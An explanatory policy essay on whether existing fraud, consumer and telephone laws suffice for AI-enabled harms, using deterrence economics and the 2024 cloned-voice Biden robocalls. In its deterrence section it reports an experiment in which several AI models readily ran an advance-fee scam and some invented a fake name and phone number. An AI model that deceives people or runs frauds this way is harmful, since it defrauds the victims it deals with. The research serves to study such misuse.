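# Whether existing laws and enforcement are enough for harms caused with AI

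## The argument that existing law is enough for AI

Governments can respond to harm done with artificial intelligence (AI) either by enforcing generally applicable laws or by writing AI-specific rules. Generally applicable laws, such as the ban on fraud, forbid conduct whatever tool a person uses. AI-specific rules impose duties because a system is AI, such as testing a model before release or telling customers that they are talking to a machine. Laws against fraud and money laundering, and rules on lobbying, are much older than today's AI systems, and police, prosecutors, consumer agencies and bank supervisors enforce them every day.

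Some lawyers, officials and trade groups think existing laws and enforcement are enough. Critics answer that AI changes how many offences there are, how fast they happen and who can be held responsible, so controls designed for human offenders may fail even when the conduct is plainly a crime. Much of the argument has taken place in the United States, in the debate over whether Congress should stop states from passing their own AI laws. The argument is easier to follow if we separate the question of whether the conduct is illegal from the question of whether anyone can enforce the law in time.

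### Four premises

The normal-mechanisms argument is the claim that the laws and agencies that already deal with fraud, lobbying abuse and financial crime deserve a presumption of adequacy when the offender uses AI. Nobody campaigns under that name. It is a label for a family of arguments that regulators, think tanks and trade associations have made separately, and hardly any of them spell out every step. In full it runs like this:

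1. The harm is a known wrong. Tricking someone out of money with a cloned voice is still deception.
2. The law forbids that wrong whatever tool the wrongdoer uses.
3. The agencies, prosecutors and courts that enforce the law now can also enforce it when AI is involved.
4. If a gap does appear, legislatures, agencies and judges can mend it at that point, at a tolerable cost.

So, the argument concludes, AI-specific rules can wait until someone demonstrates a gap.

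A lawyer can check the first two premises by reading statutes and cases. If they fail, there is a coverage gap, meaning that no existing law forbids some harmful conduct, or that the conduct falls outside the legal definition of an offence. The premise about enforcement concerns staff, evidence and time, so reading statutes cannot confirm it. If it fails, there is a capacity gap, meaning that the conduct is illegal but the authorities cannot detect, trace or punish it often enough or fast enough. The last premise is a forecast about how quickly institutions repair themselves. People who make the argument tend to write much more about the law than about its enforcement.

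### What speaks for it

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that general laws apply to new technologies without amendment because they target the harm or the bad actor. In its best example, lawyers filed briefs citing cases that an AI system had invented, and judges sanctioned them under the ordinary rules of professional conduct, without a statute on AI in litigation. The example supports the argument, but this kind of misconduct is unusually easy to catch, because the offender signs the document and hands it to the judge, and the opposing lawyer has every reason to look up the citations.

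State consumer law is a harder test of the argument. Every state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can use laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which aren't written for any particular technology. Frazier (2025), in *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?*, describes how the Texas attorney general used one against Pieces, a company whose AI tool summarised patient records for at least four large hospitals. The state alleged that the tool was much less accurate than the company advertised. Under a settlement in September 2024, Pieces had to correct its accuracy estimates and make sure hospital staff knew the tool's limits. The case also supports the premise that existing law can be enforced, though Pieces was easy to find and had made its claims publicly.

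Agencies also know their own sectors. In 2024 FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, issued a notice on AI that added no obligations and pointed firms to existing rules. Cato cites the notice as the model to follow. But an agency that knows its sector may not have worked out how its law applies to AI. In 2020 the White House budget office asked federal agencies to list their legal powers over AI. *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, by two progressive policy groups, Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress, reports that only the health department appears to have replied in detail.

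The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) makes the fullest economic case, in comments to the White House science office. ICLE argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electric power, and that nobody knows yet what most of its uses will be. A legislature that writes a detailed rule now will probably make what economists call targeting errors, banning some useful things and missing some harmful ones. Waiting therefore has an option value, because a regulator can still write a rule later, with evidence from real failures, whereas a mistaken rule stays in force because no market pressure removes it. Early rules also favour large firms, which can spread the fixed cost of lawyers and paperwork over more sales. This argument reflects an older worry that industries shape the rules meant to restrain them. The less a legislature understands a technology, the more it depends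 on the industry to explain it.

ICLE cites space tourism as a precedent. In 2004 Congress barred the aviation regulator from writing rules to protect passengers on commercial spaceflights until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred, and an industry grew up in the meantime. But the regulator still had to license every launch and enforce safety standards for the general public, and passengers had to receive written warnings and give informed consent. Congress waived protection only for people who chose the risk. For everyone on the ground, it kept a duty that applied before any harm occurred. Victims of AI-assisted fraud are in the same position as the people on the ground, because they did not choose the risk.

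ICLE also concedes that many federal rules assume a human operator. Pilots need a medical certificate, for example, and a car's brakes must respond to a foot. ICLE wants agencies to loosen such rules so that useful AI can be deployed, but the problem may extend beyond safety rules. Criminal law may also assume a human mind, since many offences require proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness. ICLE's own evidence also weakens the claim that institutions fix gaps as they appear. General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car in January 2018. The road-safety regulator took 15 months just to invite public comment, and the company withdrew the request in 2020, still without an answer.

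### One premise, opposite policies

The best-known statement of the premise that existing laws cover AI came from Lina Khan, who wanted more enforcement and meant it as a warning to companies. In April 2023 Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, joined officials from the justice department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in pledging to apply their existing powers to automated systems. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," Khan said in the FTC's announcement (2023), adding that AI tools could already "turbocharge fraud". That October, The Washington Times (2023) reported, Khan listed the laws in question: those against unfair competition, collusion, discrimination and deception.

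Governing for Impact and the Center for American Progress took the same premise further and drew more than 80 recommendations for agency action from statutes already in force. They still considered new legislation necessary and saw existing powers as what agencies could use while Congress failed to act. They also warned that their plan would be weaker if the Supreme Court cut back Chevron deference, as they expected. Under that doctrine, courts had for decades deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Court overturned it in June 2024, so an agency that stretches an old law to cover AI now has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

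NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, opposes new AI rules on the grounds that existing law already covers AI's harms. Its handout lists those harms beside the law or agency that already deals with each. It pairs hiring bias with the employment commission, and deceptive marketing with the securities regulator and the FTC. Some pairings are weaker than others. For bias in policing and sentencing, the handout lists the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges and has no authority over city police departments. For deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), it lists private lawsuits and state laws on revenge porn, but a lawsuit is little use to a victim who cannot find out whom to sue.

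Cato also quotes the "no AI exemption" line, crediting it to Rohit Chopra, who then ran the consumer finance bureau, and uses it to defend a moratorium on state AI laws. Within about two years, the same sentence had been used both to threaten prosecution and to argue that lawmakers should hold back. These uses are logically consistent, because the fact that fraud law applies to AI doesn't determine how many investigators to hire or whether developers should also have to test their systems first. People answer those questions based on their other commitments. The positions can still be hard to reconcile, because the case for relying on existing enforcers gets weaker the less they are allowed to do. Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the FTC in September 2023, worried that it would police AI aggressively without authorisation from Congress. Two years later, he introduced a moratorium on state AI laws,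 the kind of measure Cato defends on the ground that existing law already does much of what is needed.

The argument has had the most practical weight in the push for a moratorium on state AI laws. Preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, would leave general laws and federal agencies to deal with harms from AI. The Senate rejected a moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and in December supporters failed to attach preemption to a defence bill, as Bloomberg Law reported. President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. One clause directs the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The order would thus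 use the ban that Khan had promised to enforce against AI companies to strike down AI-specific rules.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI, and to rely instead on industry standards and existing regulators "with subject matter expertise". The proposal also said states should have no role in regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (quoted in PYMNTS). ABC News (2026) found that states were still increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

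Since then, bills in Congress have moved away from relying on existing law alone. A bipartisan House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 would have barred states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", but Law360 noted that it would also have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that even this did too little. A Senate draft in September went further, combining preemption with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days after that report, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged the Senate to set binding federal standards as a minimum and let states add to them. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety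 talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. After the November elections, Senate Democrats were debating how to legislate quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press (2026), and Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote to ask the next majority leader for a "day-one plan". Most of these proposals keep part of the normal-mechanisms argument, leaving ordinary wrongs to general law while adding federal rules for the most capable models.

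That division depends on telling the two sorts of law apart, which is difficult when a state tries to fill a gap in its law. The moratorium proposals that Cato describes would block a state law only if its "primary purpose" was to regulate AI. They left unclear whether a state could amend its fraud statute to say that it includes fraud by AI. Cato thinks that should be allowed and suggests that Congress say so. But some gaps are specific to AI. Before Congress passed its own ban in May 2025, more than a dozen states had made it a crime to produce and distribute AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. Someone who argues both that gaps can be filled as they appear and that states should not be allowed to pass AI laws is relying on Congress to fill them.

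### The law of the horse

Lawyers had most of this argument about the internet in the 1990s. At a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace, the federal judge Frank Easterbrook said the field made as much sense as a "law of the horse". Many cases involve people selling horses, racing them or being kicked by them, but a student who collected those cases would learn less about injuries than one who studied the general law of torts. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) concluded that lawmakers should get the general rules right and then apply them to computers. It argued that lawmakers would understand the technology badly and that "error in legislation is common", especially when technology moves fast. It added that interest groups increase the risk of error, and gave the example of a special provision for agricultural fairs in the copyright statute.

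The article was mostly about copying. Easterbrook recognised that computers make infringement cheaper, so there may be more of it than existing prosecutors can handle, and that this could justify hiring more. But Easterbrook denied that it was a reason to rewrite the offence, because "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance". The article did support new rules where the law was silent, and recommended creating property rights in such cases, as on who owned an internet domain name.

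Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that law is only one of four things that restrain people. The others are social norms, market prices and what Lessig called architecture, the physical or technical make-up of a place. A ban on selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child. The same ban was very hard to enforce on the internet of the 1990s because a website could not see who was asking. The law had not changed, but it had implicitly relied on sellers being able to see their customers.

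Lessig proposed using law to change the architecture. The article sketches a statute under which browsers would offer a children's mode, websites would have to refuse adult material to any browser in that mode, and the FBI could use an automated browser to find sites that did not comply. The offence would stay the same but become enforceable again. Several AI-specific rules now under discussion, such as a duty to mark synthetic audio, have the same structure.

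Despite the mockery, both accept that a new technology can weaken a law's enforcement while leaving the law intact, but they disagree about the remedy. If a technology only makes an offence easier to commit, Easterbrook's extra prosecutors are a sensible answer, at least until there are too many offences for any staff a government would fund. If it removes information that enforcement relied on, extra prosecutors do not help much. More police officers in the 1990s, for example, could not have told a website how old its visitors were. Which of these effects AI has will vary by offence, and finding out requires evidence about each one.

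### Five tests

An existing control has to pass five tests before anyone can call it adequate for a given harm.

- Coverage: does a law already forbid the conduct, and does what happened meet every element of the offence, including any mental element?
- Detection: does the victim, or anyone with the power to act, find out that it happened?
- Attribution: can investigators establish which person or organisation is responsible?
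- Sanction or remedy: can a court or agency punish that party enough to matter, or compensate the victim?
- Speed: does all of this happen before the harm is complete, or before the offender has moved on to the next victim?

Failing the first test means there is a coverage gap, while passing it but failing any of the others means there is a capacity gap. Coverage depends only on the wording of the law, not on how many offenders the authorities catch. The other four results depend on things a statute cannot determine by making conduct illegal, such as whether a victim complains, whether a payment leaves a trail or whether the offender is within the court's reach. Deterrence depends on them too, because offenders consider the likelihood of punishment as well as its severity.

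Insurance has gaps both in what the law covers and in detecting violations. Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) reviewed five areas of American consumer law in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* and found that existing rules cover a good deal. Every state bans insurers from discriminating by race, religion or national origin, and the ban presumably still applies when software sets the price. But most states let insurers use other data that correlate with a protected trait, so an AI system that infers a customer's religion from shopping habits may break no law. Also, when the paper was written, no state required insurers to tell customers that an AI system had set their premium or reviewed their claim. A customer whom the system treated illegally might never suspect it, even though the law covers the case.

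The same survey also bears on speed, because general consumer statutes provide for punishment or compensation only after harm has occurred and do not oblige a lender to audit its model first. Frazier, who favours relying on state attorneys general, acknowledges that many of their offices lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and that consumers who feel cheated often cannot work out how to complain. Frazier's answer, like Easterbrook's, is to fund those offices and leave the substance of the law unchanged. A lack of enforcement capacity does not by itself justify an AI-specific rule, since plenty of ordinary fraud went unpunished before AI. A critic still has to show that AI widens the gap in enforcement and that a new rule would narrow it more cheaply than hiring more investigators would.

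If existing law is "presumed" adequate, anyone who wants a new rule must first prove that there is a gap. ICLE says that regulation should correct "demonstrated market failures". This burden seems right when the question is whether existing law covers an act. General words like "fraud" usually apply to new tools, and a critic who says otherwise ought to be able to name an act that the law does not cover.

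The presumption that existing law is enough is almost impossible to disprove when harms go undetected. Offences that nobody notices produce no cases, and the small number of cases then looks like proof that the law is working. The option-value argument assumes that a bad rule is hard to undo while the harm from waiting can be put right later. Where that harm is permanent, the same reasoning supports acting early. The opposite presumption also has drawbacks, as General Motors found when it had to win an exemption before it could deploy a car. It would be fairer to ask each side to prove what it has the means to prove. Those who call enforcement adequate can ask agencies for their records of complaints, investigations, recoveries and delays. The FTC reported in 2023 that consumers had registered thousands of concerns about AI in its complaint database over twelve months. Judging whether enforcement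 is adequate would require knowing how many of those complaints led to an investigation, and how long that took.

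## How scale and speed affect deterrence

Records of investigations matter beyond the individual cases, because punishing one offender should also discourage others. The usual starting point for working out how well this works is a model from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this account criminals need no unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, an offence pays when

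*g* > *c* + *p* × *S*

where *g* is the gain, *c* is the cost of committing the offence (including what the offender could have earned honestly in the same time), *p* is the chance of punishment and *S* is the sanction, expressed in money.

Becker concentrated on *p* and *S* because governments can choose how many police to hire and how heavily to punish. With AI, *c* matters at least as much. It represents friction: the cost, effort and skill that limit wrongdoing even where nobody enforces the law. Online fraud used to involve a lot of friction. A scam that takes a few dollars from each victim is profitable only at scale, as Squire points out in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), and scammers used to have to pay people to talk to all those victims.

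### An invented scam

Software can make a fraud worth attempting even when the law and its enforcement stay the same. A hypothetical scam yields $1,000 when it works, and it works once in 200 attempts, so each attempt brings in $5 on average. If an attempt costs $6, mostly in wages, the scam loses money even if nobody enforces the law. If software cuts the cost to $0.10, each attempt makes an average profit of $4.90.

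Real prices can be lower than the invented ten cents. Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, had ten AI models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the seller offers free patio furniture, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The same model played the buyer. Squire gave plain instructions and didn't try to get around the models' safeguards. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying in advance, usually by the third exchange. The experiment cost about $18, or 2.5 cents per payment.

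The success rate is weak evidence of how real people would respond, because Squire wrote the buyers to want the furniture and to be open to persuasion. The cost is more informative, although it leaves out the marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. xAI's Grok refused every time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus usually agreed to take payment only on delivery. But an offender can choose another model, and four of the more compliant ones cost less than half a cent per payment.

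Cheaper attempts also expose more people to attack. In the invented scam, the smallest haul worth pursuing falls from $1,200 to $20. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes the same effect in extortion, with a prototype that uses a language model to run an entire attack for about $0.70. Gangs that needed skilled teams had favoured large targets, and average payouts exceeded $2 million by 2025. Automation makes smaller targets profitable, and police often have less reason to investigate a small loss.

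Other crimes may not be profitable yet. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) concluded that the AI-assisted attacks it described, such as blackmail tailored to each victim, probably still cost more than they would earn. It also reported that the cost of a given level of model performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years.

### Adding the police

Becker's simplest measure of what police and courts produce is the number of offences they clear by conviction, which equals *p* times the number of offences. If their capacity stays fixed at *K* punishments a year, then once offences exceed *K*, *p* is about *K* divided by the number of offences.

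Suppose the authorities can punish 500 frauds a year, and each punishment costs the offender the equivalent of $50,000. A completed fraud brings in $1,000 and takes 200 attempts, which now cost $20 in total, so the profit before any punishment is $980. Fraud is unprofitable when the expected cost of punishment is more than $980.

| Completed frauds a year | Expected sanction per fraud, 500 punishments a year | Expected sanction per fraud, 5,000 punishments a year |
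|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 25,500 | $980 | $9,800 |
| 100,000 | $250 | $2,500 |
| 255,000 | $98 | $980 |

With 500 punishments a year, the expected sanction stops deterring fraud above about 25,500 frauds a year. If AI tools let the authorities punish ten times as many, that threshold rises to about 255,000, and the expected sanction at 100,000 frauds returns to $2,500. But an attempt still costs ten cents instead of $6, so the country depends entirely on police to prevent a scam that the higher cost used to keep away without them.

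### Two stable states

Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, uses the term "enforcement swamping" for the fall in each offender's risk as the number of offenders grows, and illustrates it with a car park. Every day 1,000 commuters choose between paying $10 to park legally and taking a shopper's space, where the fine is $30. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If all the commuters park illegally, each has a one-in-ten chance of a ticket, so the expected fine is only $3 and breaking the rule is cheaper. If everyone else parks legally, a lone offender is sure to get a ticket, so paying the $10 is cheaper. Both situations are stable because nobody gains by changing alone. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers, where the expected fine equals the fee. Two towns with the same rules, fines and staff could therefore have very different amounts of illegal parking.

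When each attempt costs $6, the invented scam has one stable state, which is no fraud. When each attempt costs ten cents, it also has a second stable state, with high fraud, in which volume grows until offenders run out of victims or of ways to move the money. Cheap attempts don't lead to that state by themselves, because while frauds are rare each new offender still faces a high risk of punishment. The number of frauds first has to pass 25,500, which takes about five million attempts. Those attempts would have cost over $30 million at the old price and cost about $510,000 at the new one. Fraud could pass this threshold if many people started at once, or if a few ran software that made millions of attempts before investigators opened a case.

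Automation could make enforcement easier if only a few people are responsible and investigators can find them. Ten operators might run 10,000 frauds each, and authorities that can punish 500 cases could easily handle ten. But a $50,000 sanction would hardly deter operators who each make $9.8 million. The penalty would have to grow with the number of victims, and some offenders could not pay it, so much of the value of an arrest would come from shutting down the operation.

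Kleiman's remedies mostly support the case for better enforcement over new law. Three extra attendants would raise the expected fine to $12, making legal parking cheaper. As commuters stopped parking illegally, the risk of a fine would rise for the rest, and eventually the extra staff could move to another car park. Even a single attendant could succeed by always starting at the front and telling commuters so. The front spaces would empty, and the area where a fine was certain would spread backwards. But parked cars stay put and carry number plates, whereas investigators who want to concentrate on one group of online fraudsters first have to identify them. In Squire's experiment, when the wariest buyer asked for a person who could be found, some models invented a name and phone number.

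Timing also affects how much enforcement is needed. In *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016) modelled what happens when a policy change makes illegal trade more rewarding, and found that the same enforcement resources have more effect before the market grows than after. In the invented example, 500 punishments a year can hold fraud below 25,500 cases, but pushing it back from 100,000 takes nearly 2,000 punishments a year. This is a problem for the normal-mechanisms argument for waiting until someone demonstrates a gap.

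Extra enforcement staff may not arrive in time, and may not be enough if they do. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, start from the fact that tax inspectorates, regulators and police forces cannot expand at short notice. In their model, the same conditions can produce either low crime or a crime wave, and adding enforcement resources can sometimes make crime worse. They also find that during a crime wave it helps to punish moderate offences less than severe ones, because offenders have less reason to stick to milder offences if every offence carries the maximum penalty.

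### Speed

The calculations so far leave out delay. Even when punishment is certain, a conviction two years later can't prevent the original loss, though it may discourage the next offender. In the furniture scam, the buyer pays within a few messages and discovers the fraud only when nothing arrives. Delay also weakens deterrence. Kleiman argues that many offenders are impulsive and give too much weight to the present, so a quick punishment usually deters them more than an equally severe one that comes later. Offenders also take time to notice that their risk has changed. If profits arrive today and the first arrests come next year, people may keep joining a fraud long after the police have started to act on it.

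An offender gains only what they can keep, so a bank that recalls a payment lowers the offender's gain, *g*, without punishing anyone. But the bank usually has to act before the money leaves the banking system. Faster payments to more accounts would give banks less time to act, even if every fraud were eventually discovered.

Tactics can also change faster than the controls against them. Defenders often recognise attacks because criminals reuse scripts, spam and website templates. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) notes that generative AI can vary this material and make it look more human, which makes pattern matching less effective. A rule that lists suspicious techniques may be out of date before it takes effect, but a general ban on fraud avoids this problem. Fast-changing tactics are therefore a stronger reason to speed up detection than to rewrite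 the offence.

### How well the model fits real offenders

Real offenders respond more to *p* than to *S*. Nagin's research review, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US justice department's research institute, calls certainty "vastly more powerful". Becker's model can explain this only if offenders on balance like taking risks. Kleiman's explanation is that people undervalue distant consequences and small chances of disaster.

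Whichever explanation is right, longer sentences are a poor remedy for swamping. In theory, raising the sanction from $50,000 to $196,000 would restore the balance at 100,000 frauds a year. But the chance of punishment would still be one in 200, and offenders respond most to that chance. Becker saw why governments are drawn to severity anyway. Extra police, judges and juries cost money, while a heavier penalty for the few who are caught appears to deter as much for less.

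For some scams, the chance of being caught was already tiny before AI could run a conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting scams, in which fraudsters court victims online for weeks and then steer them into fake investments. At that rate, a $50,000 sanction has an expected cost of less than $25. AI can't weaken enforcement much further there, so its main effect would be to reduce friction. That would also be its main effect on offenders who ignore the risk of being caught, since they still respond to whether a scam makes money.

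The need for labour still limited scams to some extent when Gressel and colleagues did their research. They interviewed 145 people from inside scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% did scripted chat, the work that AI could most easily take over. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards described using ChatGPT daily, for tasks such as translation and polishing messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Model prices may since have fallen enough to remove that obstacle, though weeks of courtship use far more text than Squire's short furniture sale.

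The quality of the conversation seems to be a smaller obstacle. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with a person and an AI agent, without telling them that one was an AI. When asked to install a harmless app, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the person's. The sample is small, and the human chat partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so the result doesn't show that AI outperforms experienced scammers. In the compounds, senior staff still handled the final extraction of money and the laundering, which insiders considered too important to automate.

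Hughes and colleagues found little disruption from AI in underground cybercrime communities, based on discussions drawn from a collection of more than 100 million posts. Criminals there already relied on ready-made scripts, so coding assistants saved beginners little effort. AI had mostly spread in areas that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and the manipulation of search rankings, and in some romance scams. The researchers consider administration, customer management and cashing out the harder parts of growing a cybercrime business. The paper came out in March 2026, before the newest models, and it excludes the organised crime groups that run scam compounds. It is still good evidence that making text easier to produce doesn't by itself transform every kind of crime.

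The difficulty of cashing out has limited fraud before. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) describes American banking around 2010, when a thief with a stolen password could order a transfer but the bank could reverse it. The thief therefore sent the money to a "mule", often an unwitting recruit, who forwarded it by an irreversible route and kept a commission. Mules were so scarce that stolen logins sold for only about 5% of the money in the account. Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small drop in stolen passwords would not reduce fraud.

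By the same reasoning, AI that finds more victims won't increase fraud if nobody can move the extra money. If money mules in the invented example could handle only 15,000 frauds a year, the total would stay below the tipping point however cheap attempts became. Cryptocurrency has probably loosened this limit. Gressel and colleagues report that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years.

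### Does AI help offenders or enforcers more?

If AI multiplies both frauds and punishments by ten, each offender's risk stays the same, but ten times as many people lose money. Increasing punishments as fast as frauds is therefore not enough to protect victims. It may also be hard, because *K* depends on the slowest step in enforcement. Software might sort complaints and trace payments ten times faster, but if prosecutors and courts can still handle only 500 cases, *K* remains 500. Offenders are not limited by court capacity, but cashing out is a slow step for them.

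Defenders can also use AI to make scams harder to carry out, by blocking messages or warning victims. At ten cents an attempt, the invented scam breaks even when one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, so defences would have to cut its success rate fifty-fold to make it unprofitable without help from the police. The evidence that they can do this is mixed. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through widely used moderation filters, which flagged none of them, probably because friendly messages look harmless one at a time. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that the safeguards built into mainstream models were limiting new harms. In Squire's experiment, Meta's Muse model played both seller and buyer. The seller often broke off the sale to warn the buyer, but the buyer sometimes dismissed the warning as an attack on its instructions.

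The balance between offenders and enforcers probably differs from crime to crime. Offenders gain most where conversation is most of the work, cashing out is easy and the culprit is hard to trace. The gains for enforcement are largest when an agency already holds the records and can act on a match without a long trial, for instance by suspending a licence.

### What would show that a crime had crossed the threshold

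To show that AI had made a crime profitable, researchers would need to know the cost of an attempt and its success rate against real people, before and after offenders adopted AI. Rising losses alone would not be enough, because losses can also rise when more people report them or when cashing out gets easier. If the cost of an attempt fell from above the expected haul to below it, and attempts then increased, that would suggest offenders were trying more often because attempts had become cheaper. A fall in the typical loss per victim would also fit, because smaller sums would now be worth pursuing.

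If offences were swamping enforcement, the number of punishments per offence would fall as offences rose. Victim surveys would give a better count of offences than police files, since an overloaded agency may stop recording cases it cannot pursue. The time from offence to report, account freeze and sanction would show whether speed was part of the problem. Prices in criminal markets could also help, since money mules should be able to demand higher commissions if AI made victims plentiful while cashing out stayed difficult.

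Researchers could separate AI's effect from other causes by comparing frauds that depend on long conversations with frauds that don't. A temporary crackdown with extra investigators would test whether fraud has two stable levels, one low and one high. If fraud stayed low after the investigators left, the crackdown had probably pushed it back past a tipping point. If it returned at once, offenders were probably responding to low costs, and the authorities would need to keep the extra staff or make attempts expensive again.

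## The 2024 cloned-voice robocalls in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state got a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in it. "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," the voice said. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script, and a New Orleans street magician had turned it into audio with voice-cloning software. A federal regulator, state prosecutors and a group of voters each took legal action against Kramer under laws that were not written for AI, with very different results.

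The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone carriers, used emails, texts and payment records to reconstruct how the calls were prepared over a weekend. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed the script at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. The magician used software from the company ElevenLabs and received $150. Kramer had already asked Voice Broadcasting, a firm that makes automated calls, to place about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. The firm had placed 9,581 by 7:12 that evening, about an hour after the calls began.

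Kramer told reporters that sending the calls cost $500, according to Reuters' *Consultant fined $6M for Biden fake robocalls*. On those figures, each call cost about seven cents, close to the ten cents per attempt in the hypothetical scam. Most of that paid for ordinary automated calling. The $150 bought a passable imitation of the president in little over an hour.

Kramer also wanted the calls to show a local number so that people would pick up. He looked through federal campaign filings and chose the number of Kathleen Sullivan, a former state Democratic Party chair who was running a campaign to get voters to write in Biden's name. Displaying a false number is known as spoofing. Voice Broadcasting then added a line telling people to call the same number if they wanted no more calls. Sullivan had received 11 calls from strangers by about 8 p.m., and she reported the matter to the state attorney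 general's office the next morning.

### Tracing the calls

Investigators could trace the calls, although Kramer had told the magician that spoofing made this impossible. Spoofing changes only the number the recipient sees, so each company that handles a call can still tell investigators which company it came from. The Industry Traceback Group, a telecoms consortium that traces calls under federal law, followed some of the calls back to Lingo Telecom, the first carrier on their route. Lingo named Life Corporation, which named its sister company, Voice Broadcasting, and Voice Broadcasting's client, Kramer.

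Life's reply to the FCC's subpoena is dated February 7, 17 days after the calls. The magician went public on February 23 and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later, so investigators appear to have had Kramer's name before either man came forward. Pindrop, a security company, matched the audio to ElevenLabs' software, but the phone companies' records were enough for investigators to find the customer without working out who had made the recording.

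The number of calls is less clear from the records. The voters who later sued said Lingo carried 13,235, a figure that seems to come from Lingo's own reply to a subpoena. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) notes that the FCC never verified it.

### What the telephone laws required

On February 8 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The ruling made cloned-voice robocalls illegal unless the recipient had agreed to them beforehand or an exemption applied (Telecompetitor, *FCC Settles Robocall Case for $1M*).

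The ruling came quickly but mattered less to this case than its timing suggests, because Kramer's message was a recording and so was "prerecorded" whether software or a human impressionist had produced the voice. The ruling probably matters more for calls in which software talks live with whoever answers, since that speech is not recorded in advance.

The FCC fined Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids knowingly causing a false number to appear with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The content of the call does not matter. A victim suing for fraud normally has to prove that they relied on the lie, but the FCC did not have to show that anyone had believed the message or stayed at home. It found that Kramer intended to deceive voters and to harm Sullivan, who had to deal with the callbacks. Kramer had told investigators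 that using Sullivan's number was "a deliberate move by me".

FCC staff verified 3,000 of the calls as the basis for the fine. The commission charged $1,000 for each, then doubled the total to $6 million because the conduct was intentional, harmful and egregious. Kramer confirmed that he had received the notice but never contested it.

American carriers have to attach a digital signature to a call, showing how sure they are that the caller is entitled to use the number. Lingo gave Kramer's calls the highest grade without checking, which made other carriers less likely to spot the spoofing, according to the FCC (2024). The agency proposed a $2 million penalty for this and settled in August 2024 for $1 million and a compliance plan (Mintz, *Telephone and Texting Compliance News*, 2024). Commissioner Simington wrote that although the case touched on deepfakes, it was fundamentally about oversight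 of this signature system (*Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, 2024).

The signature rule applies before the phone rings, and it has nothing to do with AI. It resembles Lessig's proposal for a children's mode in browsers because it restores information that spoofing had taken from carriers. An accurate grade might not have stopped the calls, but the rule was the only legal control in the case that could have worked before the vote.

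### Why the jury acquitted

State prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. By his trial in June 2025 he faced 11 counts of each, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Each felony carried up to seven years in prison. Kramer admitted organising the calls, but the jury acquitted him on every count.

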